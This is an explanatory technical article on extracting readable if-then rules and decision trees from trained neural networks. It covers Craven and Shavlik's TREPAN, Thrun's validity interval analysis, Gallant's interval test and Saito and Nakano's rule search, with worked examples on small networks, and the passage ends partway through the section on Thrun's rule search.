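# TREPAN and validity interval analysis: extracting rules from neural networks by queries and by interval proofs

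## Extracting rules from neural networks before 1993

Rule extraction means describing a trained neural network in a form people can read, usually a set of if-then rules or a decision tree. Work on it began in the late 1980s. By then, neural networks were classifying some kinds of data more accurately than methods whose results people could inspect, but nobody could look at a trained network and see what it had learned.

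Two methods from the 1990s describe how a neural network's outputs depend on its inputs, whereas many earlier methods translated the network unit by unit. TREPAN, by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, runs the network on chosen inputs and fits a decision tree to its classifications. Validity interval analysis (VIA), by Sebastian Thrun of the University of Bonn, passes ranges of values through the network and can prove that a rule holds for every input it covers. Both methods grew out of a few existing ideas.

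### What a network computes

A feed-forward network consists of layers of simple processing units, and values move through it only from input to output. Each input unit holds the value of one feature, such as a patient's cholesterol level, but a feature with several discrete values usually gets one input unit per value. Most networks have at least one hidden layer between the inputs and the outputs.

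Every hidden or output unit does the same small calculation. It multiplies each value that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant of its own, the bias. For unit *i*, with *a*ⱼ the value arriving from unit *j*, *w*ᵢⱼ the weight on that connection and θᵢ the bias:

netᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ⱼ + θᵢ

This sum is the unit's net input. The unit applies a transfer function to it to compute its activation. A common choice was the logistic function, *a*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−netᵢ)), a smoothed step that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A net input of 0 gives an activation of 0.5, and a net input of 4 already gives 0.98.

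A decision procedure turns the output activations into a class. With a single logistic output unit, the procedure might return "yes" when the activation exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when the net input is above zero. With one output unit per class, it usually returns the class whose unit has the highest activation.

A network without hidden units can only separate classes by a linear boundary. Hidden units remove that restriction, but they also cause much of the difficulty in interpreting a trained network. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives several reasons. One is that a typical network of the time had hundreds or thousands of weights. Another is that a feature may have no fixed effect. In a network that computes "exactly one of *a* and *b*", switching *a* on raises the output when *b* is off and lowers it when *b* is on, so the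 effect of *a* cannot be described without reference to *b*.

The worst case is a distributed representation, in which a meaningful property of the input corresponds to a pattern of activation across many hidden units, and each hidden unit takes part in many such patterns. Even a perfect description of one hidden unit may then correspond to nothing that a domain expert would recognise. Thrun set out to describe these networks in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*.

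Other algorithms learn readable rules or trees directly from data. Craven's reason for training a network instead is that no learning method is best for every problem. When a network predicts better than a tree learned from the same data, it has captured something the tree missed, which is a reason to want a description of the network.

### The task, and a network small enough to solve by hand

Craven defines the task as producing, from a trained network and its training data, a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. He judges extraction methods by four criteria.

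- **Comprehensibility:** experts in the domain can understand the description.
- **Fidelity:** the description models the network accurately.
- **Scalability:** the method still works on networks with many inputs, units and weights.
- **Generality:** the method needs no special training procedure and no particular network architecture.

A description's fidelity is how well its answers match the network's, even where the network is wrong. Its accuracy is how well they match the true labels, so a faithful description of an inaccurate network should also be inaccurate.

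A rule here is a statement that the network assigns every input meeting certain conditions to a certain class. Craven illustrates this with a perceptron, a network with no hidden layer. Its five features, *x*₁ to *x*₅, are each true (1) or false (0). Their weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the output unit's bias is −9. The perceptron outputs class 1 when the net input is above zero and class 0 otherwise.

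Take the rule "if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are true and *x*₅ is false, the class is 1". The three conditions fix part of the sum at 6 + 4 + 0 − 9 = 1. The rule leaves *x*₃ and *x*₄ open, but *x*₃ can add only 0 or 4, and *x*₄ has a weight of zero. The net input therefore lies between 1 and 5 for every input that the rule covers, and the rule is valid. (Craven's text gives 6 as the most that *x*₃ and *x*₄ can add; with these weights it is 4, and the conclusion stands either way.)

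The same arithmetic shows that the rule is as general as it can be. Dropping any one of its conditions widens the range of possible net inputs until it reaches below zero:

| Conditions | Lowest net input | Highest net input | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁, *x*₂, not *x*₅ | 1 | 5 | yes |
| *x*₁, *x*₂ | −3 | 5 | no |
| *x*₁, not *x*₅ | −3 | 5 | no |
| *x*₂, not *x*₅ | −5 | 5 | no |

Without "not *x*₅", for instance, the rule would also cover the input in which *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₅ are true and *x*₃ is false. The net input is then 6 + 4 − 4 − 9 = −3, so the perceptron outputs class 0.

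Two other rules are equally general: "*x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃", and "*x*₁, *x*₃ and not *x*₅". The three together cover all eight inputs, out of 32, that the perceptron puts in class 1, so they describe it exactly.

An incomplete description can still have high fidelity. If a description keeps only the rule in the first row of the table and puts all other inputs in class 0, the rule covers four of the 32 inputs, a coverage of 12.5%, and misses half of class 1. Yet if all inputs are equally likely, the description agrees with the perceptron on 28 of them, a fidelity of 87.5%. A description with no rules, which puts every input in class 0, would reach 75%. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which inputs it was measured on and how common each class is among them.

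### Searching the space of rules

A patient person can find the rules for five features by hand, but the number of candidate rules grows quickly as features are added. In a rule that joins its conditions by "and", each binary feature can appear as true, appear as false, or not appear, so *n* features allow 3ⁿ rules. The five-feature perceptron has 243 candidates, while a problem with 20 features has almost 3.5 billion.

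Several early methods treated extraction as a search through this space. The search starts from the most general rule, which has no conditions and covers everything, then adds conditions one at a time, testing each candidate rule against the network. Once a rule passes, longer rules that add conditions to it are redundant. The search must continue until it has found all, or most, of the most general valid rules.

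Saito and Nakano published one of the first such methods in 1988. They kept the search manageable by capping the number of conditions in a rule, with separate limits for conditions that require a feature to be true and conditions that require it to be false. With *n* features and a cap of *k* conditions in total, there are Σ C(*n*, *i*)·2ⁱ candidates, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*, or 9,921 for 20 features and at most three conditions. Saito and Nakano also skipped any combination of conditions that never occurs in the training data.

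Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, point out that a cap on rule length that suits one problem may not suit another. Some problems, including one of their own from molecular biology, plainly need long rules.

Saito and Nakano's test of a candidate rule has a more serious weakness. As Craven describes it, the procedure runs the network twice. In the first run, it gives the value 1 to the features that the rule requires to be true and 0 to all others. In the second, it also gives 1 to the features that the rule requires to be false. It accepts the rule if the network outputs the rule's class in the first run but not in the second.

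A small perceptron shows what can go wrong. Give four features the weights 2, −2, −2 and −2, and a bias of −1. The only inputs with a positive net input are those with *x*₁ true and the rest false, so the one valid rule for class 1 is "*x*₁, not *x*₂, not *x*₃, not *x*₄". Now cap the search at two negated conditions, and test "*x*₁, not *x*₂, not *x*₃":

- The first run uses the input (1, 0, 0, 0). The net input is 1, and the class is 1.
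- The second run uses (1, 1, 1, 0). The net input is −3, and the class is 0.

The candidate passes but is false, because it also covers (1, 0, 0, 1), where the net input is −1. The procedure never tried that input, and only the first of its two runs used an input that the rule covers. The second run checks whether the negated conditions make a difference, not whether the rule is true. Gallant's test, which passes ranges of activation through the network, accepts only valid rules.

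Even with better tests, the search for rules can take a lot of computation. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, reports a 1996 result by Golea that finding the smallest exact set of "and" rules for a trained feed-forward network is computationally hard in the worst case. Any practical method therefore has to give up exactness, brevity or the guarantee of finding every rule.

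### Decision trees and m-of-n conditions

A decision tree is another readable way to write a classifier. Each internal node holds a test, such as "is cholesterol above 200?", and each branch leads to another test or to a leaf labeled with a class. To classify a case, one starts at the root and follows the branches that match the test results until reaching a leaf.

Standard algorithms grow a tree from labelled examples, from the top down. At each node they choose a test, divide the examples by its outcome, and repeat the process on each part. C4.5, one of the two most widely used algorithms of the period, chose its tests by a variant of a measure called information gain. The measure starts from the uncertainty about the class in a set of examples *S*, in bits:

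info(*S*) = −Σⱼ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ

Here *p*ⱼ is the share of the examples that belong to class *j*. Info(*S*) is 0 when all the examples share one class, and 1 when two classes split them evenly. The gain of a test is info(*S*) minus the size-weighted average info of the parts the test creates.

For example, 8 of the 32 inputs to Craven's first perceptron are in class 1, so info(*S*) is about 0.81 bits. Splitting on *x*₁ gives 16 inputs that are all in class 0, with an info of 0, and 16 that are evenly divided between the classes, with an info of 1. The average is 0.5, so the gain is about 0.31. Splitting on *x*₂, *x*₃ or *x*₅ gains only about 0.06, and splitting on *x*₄ gains nothing. The algorithm would therefore put *x*₁ at the root.

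When *x*₁ is true, the class is 1 exactly when at least two of "*x*₂", "*x*₃" and "not *x*₅" hold. A tree that tests one feature at a time needs five more nodes below the root to express this.

An m-of-n condition does it in one. Such a condition holds when at least *m* of *n* listed conditions hold. For example, 2-of-{*a*, not *b*, *c*} is short for:

(*a* and not *b*) or (*a* and *c*) or (not *b* and *c*)

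The perceptron's three rules can be written as one, "*x*₁, and 2-of-{*x*₂, *x*₃, not *x*₅}". Towell and Shavlik arrived at such conditions in much the same way, after noticing that a search for "and" rules had returned four rules for a unit with three equal positive weights and one negative weight of the same size, and that "3 of {B, C, D, not(E)}" expressed all four. Such conditions could make the rules for real problems much easier to read, since their own version of the search produced about 300 rules in each of the two molecular-biology domains they studied.

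Alexander and Mozer observe in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* that m-of-n conditions range from "or" (*m* = 1) to "and" (*m* = *n*) and fit the way a unit with a sigmoid (S-shaped) transfer function adds up evidence. There are 393,660 such conditions for a unit with 10 inputs and more than 46 billion for one with 20. Alexander and Mozer showed that the unit's weights can be used to narrow the search. When inputs take the values −1 and +1, they needed to compare the weights with only 30 candidates for 10 inputs and 110 for 20.

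### Unit by unit, or inputs to outputs

That shortcut depends on looking at one unit at a time. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) classifies extraction methods by whether they do this. Decompositional methods extract rules for each hidden and output unit from its weights and then combine them, while pedagogical methods extract rules that link the network's inputs directly to its outputs. "Eclectic" methods mix the two. Craven draws nearly the same distinction with the terms "local" and "global".

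One of Craven's diagrams shows how the decompositional approach works. A network with five inputs and three hidden units yields four local rules:

- *y* if *h*₁ or *h*₂ or *h*₃
- *h*₁ if *x*₁ and *x*₂
- *h*₂ if *x*₂ and *x*₃ and *x*₄
- *h*₃ if *x*₅

Substituting the last three into the first gives a description of *y* in terms of the inputs alone.

Analysing one unit at a time makes the search smaller. An input with a positive weight can only push the unit towards activation, and an input with a negative weight can only hold it back. The search therefore needs to consider each feature in only one form, true or false depending on the sign of its weight, which reduces the 3ⁿ candidates to 2ⁿ. The sizes of the weights can narrow the search further. In the first perceptron *x*₁ has the largest weight, so if *x*₁ alone cannot guarantee class 1, no other single feature can.

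But the rules for *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃ treat each hidden unit as either on or off. Craven objects that hidden units in trained networks often use intermediate activations, and rounding these to 0 or 1 misdescribes the network. Larger networks also yield larger rule sets, even when the function they compute is no more complicated. With a distributed representation, the intermediate rules have no meaning of their own, so there is much less reason to write them down.

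TREPAN and VIA are both pedagogical. In Diederich's restatement of the survey, a pedagogical method treats the network as a "black box". This description fits TREPAN exactly but VIA only in part. VIA's rules relate inputs to outputs, but its proofs use every weight between them.

### Two kinds of question

The difference between the two methods is clearest in terms from learning theory. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied learners that identify an unknown set by asking questions instead of waiting for examples. Whatever answers the questions is called an oracle. Two of her question types are relevant to this comparison.

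A membership query tests whether a single element belongs to the set. A subset query tests whether every element of a given collection belongs to it. If the answer is no, the oracle also returns a counterexample, an element of the collection that is outside the set. Angluin also considers a restricted version of the subset query, in which the oracle answers only yes or no.

Her example is poker, where the unknown set contains every pair of hands in which the first beats the second. In a membership query, the learner might ask whether a pair of twos beats a pair of jacks, and the answer is no. In a subset query, the learner might ask whether the first hand always wins when it contains two or three cards of equal value. The answer is again no, with the twos against the jacks as a counterexample.

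For a neural network, the membership query becomes "which class does the network assign to this input?" and the subset query becomes "does the network assign every input in this region to class C?" Testing a rule means answering a subset query. Saito and Nakano tried to answer it with two membership queries, so a false rule could pass the test.

Angluin analyses a case that shows how much the size of the region matters. Exactly one of the 2ⁿ strings of *n* binary digits belongs to the unknown set. If each question must concern a single string, the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 questions, because each "no" rules out only one possibility. For *n* = 20 that is over a million. If questions can cover regions, the learner can ask whether a network that puts only one input in class 1 puts every input with *x*₁ true in class 0. Either answer eliminates half of the remaining candidates, so 20 such questions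 are enough.

Any network can answer a membership query in one run, whatever its architecture. Subset queries are harder because a rule with *k* conditions on *n* binary features covers 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ inputs, far too many to try one by one when *n* is large. With real-valued features there are infinitely many. For a perceptron, a simple calculation of the lowest possible net input answers the query, but this shortcut doesn't work for a network with a hidden layer. TREPAN uses only membership queries, while VIA is an attempt to answer subset queries from the weights.

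## Validity interval analysis, 1993 to 1995: proving that a rule holds

The sum that determines whether a rule holds for a perceptron doesn't work for a network with a hidden layer, because the features that the rule leaves unspecified affect the output through several hidden units at once. Stephen Gallant of Northeastern University built a rule test that first calculates a range for each hidden unit, then treats those ranges as the inputs of the output unit. Craven describes VIA as a generalised and more powerful version of this approach.

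### Gallant's forward test

Gallant built expert systems, programs that diagnose a fault or an illness from a user's answers, and he wanted them to reach conclusions before the user had answered every question. *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (Gallant, 1987) describes MACIE, a system that stores its knowledge as the weights of a network but justifies its conclusions with if-then rules. An unmeasured feature poses the same problem as a feature that a rule does not mention, because in both cases the conclusion has to hold whatever the feature's value is.

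One of his examples has three features, which take the value +1 when true and −1 when false, and three classes. The class with the highest net input wins. So far the user has supplied only V2, which is true:

| Class | Bias | Weight of V1 | Weight of V2 | Weight of V3 | Net input from bias and V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 |

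G3 is ahead of G2 by 7. V1 has weights of 3 and 2 for the two classes, and V3 has weights of −4 and −5, so each can change the gap by at most 1. The gap therefore can't fall below 5, so the program can rule out G2 without knowing either value. It then requests the value of V3, which decides between G1 and G3 whatever V1 is.

The calculation works because Gallant compares the two classes directly. If he had calculated a separate range for each class, G2's net input could have been anywhere from −10 to 4 and G3's anywhere from −3 to 11. Those ranges overlap, so they rule out nothing. They don't account for the fact that the same V1 and V3 feed both classes.

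The condition is simpler for a single unit. In Baron's *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (1994), the program can conclude whether a unit is true or false once the absolute value of the known part of its weighted sum exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the unknown weights. To produce a rule from the same comparison, the program takes the features that pushed the unit towards its conclusion and adds them in order of weight until their weights exceed the total of the rest. Suppose a unit has weights 5, 3, −2 and 1 and no bias, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are true. A rule with *x*₁ alone fails, since 5 is less than 3 + 2 + 1. Adding *x*₂ gives 8 against 3, so "if *x*₁ and *x*₂, the unit is true" is a valid rule.

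In 1993 Gallant published a test for candidate rules that also works through hidden layers. Write [*a*ⱼ, *b*ⱼ] for the range of unit *j*'s activation. The test has five steps:

1. Fix each input that the rule mentions at the value it requires, and give every other input its full range.
2. Calculate the highest and lowest net input of each hidden unit. The highest is θᵢ plus *w*ᵢⱼ*b*ⱼ for every positive weight and *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ⱼ for every negative weight. The lowest swaps *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ.
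3. Apply the transfer function to both numbers. The logistic function always rises, so the results are the ends of the unit's activation range.
4. Do the same for the next layer, using the ranges from step 3 as its inputs.
5. Accept the rule if the whole output range lies on the rule's side of the threshold.

Levey's patent *Neural network having expert system functionality*, from the early 1990s, applied bounds of this kind to personal loan decisions. The network had 13 inputs, three hidden units and one output. For a sample applicant with two missing values, the lowest possible output was still above the threshold, so the program could approve the loan without them. It also generated rules, including one in which six values guarantee approval whatever the other seven are. For continuous features, the program assumed a range, either the minimum to the maximum in a set of data or a chosen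 number of standard deviations around the mean, so the guarantee does not cover an applicant with a more extreme value.

When several classes compete, Levey's program accepts a class as the winner only if the low end of that class's range is above the high end of every other class's range. With Gallant's three classes, this test could not have ruled out G2.

Gallant's test for networks with hidden layers is sound. Each range contains every activation that the unit can actually have, so if the output range is entirely on one side of the threshold, so is every output. But the ranges can be much too wide. Consider a small network, network A, whose inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units, with σ for the logistic function:

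*h*₁ = σ(4*x*₁ − 4*x*₂)
*h*₂ = σ(4*x*₂ − 4*x*₁)

The output unit's net input is 4*h*₁ + 4*h*₂ − 3, and the class is 1 when this is above zero. The two hidden units receive opposite net inputs, and σ(−*z*) = 1 − σ(*z*), so *h*₁ + *h*₂ is always 1. The output unit's net input is therefore always 4 − 3 = 1, so the most general rule, "every input is in class 1", is true.

The forward test cannot confirm the rule. Each hidden unit's net input ranges from −4 to 4, so its activation ranges from 0.018 to 0.982. The lowest output net input is then 4 × 0.018 + 4 × 0.018 − 3, and the test returns the range [−2.86, 4.86]. Reaching the low end would require both hidden units to be at 0.018. But *h*₁ is that low only when *x*₁ is 0 and *x*₂ is 1, and *h*₂ is then 0.982. Craven gives the general reason, which is that the test treats the units from the hidden layer onward as if they varied independently.

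Smaller regions give narrower ranges, so one remedy is to divide the input space and test each piece. If both inputs of network A are divided into the same number of equal slices, the forward test succeeds with eight slices per input, which means testing 64 boxes for a rule that needs no conditions.

Filer and Austin later built a complete rule extractor on forward intervals. Corbett-Clark (1998) reports in *Explanation from Neural Networks* that, on a problem with two features and 49 examples, the extractor needed 947 rules to reach 88% accuracy, while the network reached 96%. Loose ranges may explain only part of this result, because rectangular boxes also fit sloping or curved class boundaries badly.

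### Validity intervals on every unit

Thrun described VIA in a 1993 technical report and a 1995 conference paper. The method gives every unit, including the hidden and output units, an interval [*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ] that must contain its activation. Thrun calls these validity intervals. If nothing is known about a unit, its interval is [0, 1], the full range of the logistic function.

A set of intervals is consistent if some input to the network produces activations that all lie inside their intervals. VIA narrows the intervals step by step, removing only values that the other intervals make impossible. If an interval becomes empty, the original set was inconsistent.

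The forward test needs a unit's inputs before it can calculate anything about the unit. VIA can also reason in the opposite direction, from a limit on a unit's activation to limits on the units that feed it. The transfer function stands in the way, because it isn't linear, but each value of the logistic function comes from exactly one net input:

σ⁻¹(*a*) = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*))

Because the logistic function σ always rises, an activation in the interval [*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ] means a net input in [σ⁻¹(*a*ᵢ), σ⁻¹(*b*ᵢ)]. For example, an activation in [0, 0.5] means a net input of at most 0, with no lower limit, since σ⁻¹(0) is minus infinity. The same conversion works for any other transfer function that always rises.

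The net input is a weighted sum, so these limits are linear in the activations of the layer before. Take one layer of weights, which connects a preceding layer *P* to a succeeding layer *S*. Everything that VIA uses about this layer fits into two groups of inequalities:

*a*ₖ ≤ *x*ₖ ≤ *b*ₖ for every unit *k* in *P*
σ⁻¹(*a*ᵢ) ≤ Σₖ *w*ᵢₖ*x*ₖ + θᵢ ≤ σ⁻¹(*b*ᵢ) for every unit *i* in *S*

The next step is linear programming, which finds the highest or lowest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. With two variables, the constraints define a polygon, and the extreme value is always at one of its corners. With more variables, the polygon becomes a many-sided solid, but the extreme value is still at a corner. Thrun used the simplex algorithm, which moves from corner to corner as long as the value improves. Solving the linear program also shows when no point satisfies all the constraints.

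VIA uses these programs in two phases for each weight layer:

- **Forward phase:** for every unit *i* in *S*, find the lowest and highest net input that the constraints allow. Pass both through the transfer function to get new bounds on the unit's activation.
- **Backward phase:** for every unit *k* in *P*, find the lowest and highest value of *x*ₖ that the constraints allow. These are new bounds on that unit's activation.

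One round over a weight layer therefore takes two linear programs for every unit in the two layers it connects. Network A needs 14 in all, six for the weights into the output and eight for those into the hidden units. The forward test would need six simple sums. Thrun lists speed first among the method's limitations, because a single test can require many rounds and a search for rules requires many tests.

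VIA works through the weight layers one at a time, then starts again. A limit on the output can thus spread back to the inputs, then forward through the hidden units to tighten the output again. Thrun notes that the method also works when the units are not arranged in neat layers.

A bound changes only when the new one is tighter, so the intervals never grow. They therefore converge, but each round may bring a smaller improvement than the last, so the program needs a stopping rule. It can stop at any point and the intervals will still be correct. If an input produces activations inside all the original intervals, those activations satisfy the constraints of every weight layer, because they are the network's own activations for that input. No linear program in any round can then return a bound that excludes them, provided that the calculations are exact or allow for rounding errors.

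*The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) repeats one of Thrun's experiments, passing intervals both forward and backward through the network. The network had learned an approximation of "exactly one of the two inputs is on", with inputs anywhere between 0 and 1. The interval for one of the inputs became smaller in all five scenarios, which set extra limits on the inputs or the output. The backward steps also helped to bound the output more tightly than a forward pass could.

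### Proof by contradiction

To test the rule "every input in this region is in class C", VIA assumes that the rule's conclusion is false. It takes the input intervals from the rule's conditions and starts the hidden units with [0, 1]. If class C means an output activation above 0.5, the output unit gets the interval [0, 0.5]. VIA then narrows the intervals. If it derives a contradiction, no input in the region has an output of 0.5 or less, so the rule holds.

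Thrun words the last step a little loosely. He writes that the contradiction disproves the rule "every input in this region is outside C", and that the original rule therefore holds. Disproving that rule would only show that at least one input in the region is in C. The contradiction proves the stronger claim that no input in the region is outside C.

Network A shows the whole process. The rule has no conditions, so both inputs keep the interval [0, 1]. The assumption is that the output's net input is at most 0, which means 4*h*₁ + 4*h*₂ − 3 ≤ 0, or *h*₁ + *h*₂ ≤ 0.75.

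1. A forward phase from the inputs gives each hidden unit the interval [0.018, 0.982], as in Gallant's test.
2. A backward phase from the output uses *h*₁ + *h*₂ ≤ 0.75. Each hidden unit is at least 0.018, so the other is at most 0.732.
3. VIA returns to the weights between the inputs and the hidden units. Since σ⁻¹(0.732) is about 1.005, both 4*x*₁ − 4*x*₂ and 4*x*₂ − 4*x*₁ are at most 1.005. But if 4*x*₂ − 4*x*₁ is at most 1.005, then 4*x*₁ − 4*x*₂ is at least −1.005. This raises the lower bound on *h*₁ to σ(−1.005), or 0.268, and the same argument raises the lower bound on *h*₂.
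4. Back at the output, each hidden unit is now at most 0.75 − 0.268 = 0.482.
5. Since σ⁻¹(0.482) is about −0.072, both 4*x*₁ − 4*x*₂ and 4*x*₂ − 4*x*₁ have to be at most −0.072. That is impossible, because a number and its opposite can't both be negative.

The linear program in step 5 has no solution, so the rule is proved for all inputs, without any slicing.

The intervals for *x*₁ and *x*₂ remain [0, 1] throughout. Step 3 limits the difference between the inputs to about 0.25, but either input can still take any value as long as the other is close to it. A method that sent intervals backwards through one hidden unit at a time could not tighten the input intervals and would stop. VIA gets further because its linear program includes the limits on both hidden units at once. Within one weight layer, VIA therefore accounts for how the hidden units depend on each other through their shared inputs,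 which qualifies Craven's remark that VIA, like Gallant's test, assumes that they act independently.

When VIA converges without a contradiction, the rule may be false, or it may be true for reasons that the intervals don't capture. As Corbett-Clark puts it, VIA rejects every invalid rule but may also reject valid ones. In Angluin's terms, it either answers a subset query with a reliable "yes" or gives no answer, and it does not supply a counterexample.

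The final intervals can still help to find a counterexample. Suppose the same output calculation applied directly to two inputs, with net input 4*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 3. The rule "every input is in class 1" would be false, and VIA would converge to the interval [0, 0.75] for each input. Every counterexample would lie in the smaller square formed by these intervals, although some points in it, such as (0.7, 0.7), would be in class 1.

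In a 2015 thesis on rule extraction from deep networks, Zilke reverses the two outcomes and describes a rule as accepted if VIA converges. The method would then accept false rules, because convergence shows only that VIA found no contradiction.

### Richer rules as linear constraints

An interval for each input describes a rectangular box, but a linear program can handle any linear constraint. Rules can therefore have conditions that combine several features, and Thrun showed how to test m-of-n rules in this way. Each listed condition contributes 1 when it holds and 0 when it does not, so "*x*₂" contributes *x*₂ and "not *x*₅" contributes 1 − *x*₅. The condition 2-of-{*x*₂, *x*₃, not *x*₅} becomes:

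*x*₂ + *x*₃ + (1 − *x*₅) ≥ 2, or *x*₂ + *x*₃ − *x*₅ ≥ 1

This condition, together with *x*₁, described class 1 of Craven's five-feature perceptron. When *x*₁ is true, the perceptron's net input is 4(*x*₂ + *x*₃ − *x*₅) − 3. The condition makes the expression in parentheses at least 1, so the net input is at least 1 and the rule is valid. One linear program replaces separate checks of three "and" rules. Intervals alone could not express the condition. With *x*₁ fixed and the other four features free, they give a net input between −7 and 5, which does not prove the rule.

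Linear constraints can also describe how the inputs are coded. When three input units stand for the three values of one feature, the equation *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ = 1 excludes inputs with two units on, which would otherwise count as possible counterexamples.

A linear program treats a yes-or-no feature as a quantity that can take any value from 0 to 1, so VIA tries to prove the rule even for values that never occur. Suppose a network has one binary feature *x* and two hidden units, *h*₁ = σ(20*x* − 5) and *h*₂ = σ(20*x* − 15), and the output's net input is 4(*h*₂ − *h*₁) + 2. The net input is 1.97 at both *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, but −1.95 at *x* = 0.5. The rule "every input is in class 1" therefore holds for the feature's two possible values but not for the whole interval [0, 1], and VIA correctly fails to prove it for the interval. Testing the two values separately solves the problem here but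 requires one extra test.

Conclusions can be linear constraints too. With one output unit per class, the rule "the class is A" means that A's unit has the highest activation or, if all output units share a rising transfer function, the highest net input. For a competitor B, the opposite assumption is that B's net input is at least A's:

Σₖ (*w*_Bₖ − *w*_Aₖ)*h*ₖ + θ_B − θ_A ≥ 0

This condition is linear in the hidden activations, so it can be added to the constraints of the last weight layer. The rule fails if even one competitor can match A, so a complete proof has to derive a contradiction for each competitor. Gallant used the same differences between weights to exclude G2. VIA can use them in a network with hidden units, while computing a separate range for each output would discard them.

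### What intervals lose between layers

VIA passes only intervals from one weight layer to the next, and intervals cannot record that two units always move together. A second small network, network B, shows the effect. It has a single input *x* between 0 and 1, and four identical hidden units:

*h*₁ = *h*₂ = *h*₃ = *h*₄ = σ(4*x* − 2)

The output's net input is 4(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄) + 1. The four hidden activations cancel, so this input is always 1, and "every input is in class 1" is again true.

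Each hidden unit ranges from 0.119 to 0.881. In the forward phase, this gives the output unit a net input between −5.09, with *h*₁ and *h*₂ at their minimum and *h*₃ and *h*₄ at their maximum, and 7.09. VIA assumes a net input of at most 0, so *h*₃ + *h*₄ must exceed *h*₁ + *h*₂ by at least 0.25. But this doesn't rule out any value for any single unit. For example, *h*₁ can be at its maximum of 0.881 if *h*₂ is 0.119 and *h*₃ and *h*₄ are 0.881. No interval shrinks in the backward phase, so there is nothing new to propagate through the weights between the input and hidden units, and VIA converges at once without proving anything.

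The contradiction appears only when the constraints from both weight layers are combined. The constraints on the output weights allow *h*₃ and *h*₄ to be larger than *h*₁ and *h*₂. The constraints on the input weights make all four equal, but the analysis passes on only the interval [0.119, 0.881] for each, which permits every combination of values in that range. In network A, the assumption about the output narrowed the intervals, and the shared inputs could then narrow them further, but here the assumption does not narrow them at all.

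Thrun acknowledged that linear programming treats the weight layers separately, "resulting in an overly careful refinement of intervals", and that this can prevent VIA from detecting correct rules. This conservatism never causes VIA to accept a false rule.

Thrun also considered replacing linear programming with a nonlinear method that handles several weight layers at once. In network B, such a method could use the equality of the hidden units directly. But he warned that efficient nonlinear techniques might find rules that do not describe the network accurately. Proving a rule requires finding the lowest output anywhere in the region. A nonlinear search can stop at a local minimum, a point lower than its neighbours but not the lowest overall, and if the output there is above the threshold, the method may accept a false rule. A linear program has no such minima. Later methods compromised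 by enclosing the transfer function between straight lines, a linear relaxation that keeps enough of the link between the units in network B to prove the rule.

Some of the difficulty lies in the problem itself. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that deciding whether a set of "and" rules holds for a network is co-NP-complete. For the networks in that proof, one short counterexample is enough to refute a false rule. But unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so a fast test that never accepts a false rule must fail to confirm some true ones.

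VIA can often recover a missed rule by testing smaller regions. If it proves a rule separately for every slice of a region, the rule holds for the whole region. For network B, four equal slices of the input are enough. In the slice from 0.25 to 0.5, each hidden unit starts with the interval [0.269, 0.500]. For the output to be in the wrong class, *h*₃ + *h*₄ still has to exceed *h*₁ + *h*₂ by at least 0.25:

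| Round | Interval of each hidden unit | Largest possible excess | Excess needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.269 to 0.500 | 0.462 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.288 to 0.481 | 0.386 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.345 to 0.424 | 0.159 | 0.25 |

In the first round, the assumption lowers the upper bound on *h*₁ and *h*₂ to 0.481 and raises the lower bound on *h*₃ and *h*₄ to 0.288. If *h*₁ were above 0.481, *h*₃ and *h*₄ could not exceed *h*₁ + *h*₂ by enough, even at their maximum of 0.500. All four units depend on the same *x*, so the backward phase limits *x* to the range from 0.274 to 0.481, and the next forward phase gives all four units this narrower interval. The second round narrows the interval again, and the third reaches a contradiction.

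Forward intervals prove the rule for a slice only if the hidden units vary by less than 0.125 within it. VIA needs them to vary by less than 0.25, because below that width the assumption can tighten a bound and start the process. Hidden activations change fastest near *x* = 0.5. With three slices, they vary by 0.32 in the middle slice, and with four they vary by at most 0.231. VIA therefore needs four slices, while the forward test needs eight.

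The difference between four tests and eight hardly matters for one input, particularly as each of VIA's tests is slower, but the number of boxes multiplies with every input that needs slicing. Ten inputs with four slices each would make about a million boxes to test, and ten with eight slices each would make more than a billion.

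## Thrun's rule search and the robot-arm experiment

VIA can prove a given rule but does not generate candidate rules, and with real-valued inputs there are infinitely many boxes to try. Thrun describes two ways to generate candidates. One grows a box outwards from a single example, and the other starts with the whole input space and splits it. He also suggests taking candidates from a decision tree learned from the network's training data.

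### Growing a box from one example

The growing search begins with a single input, the seed, and the class that the network gives it. The seed is a box of zero width, because each feature's interval starts and ends at the same value. VIA confirms the rule for this box at once, since a forward pass through such intervals computes the network's output. The program then widens the box a little and runs VIA again. If VIA proves that every input in the larger box is in the seed's class, the program keeps that box and tries to widen it further.

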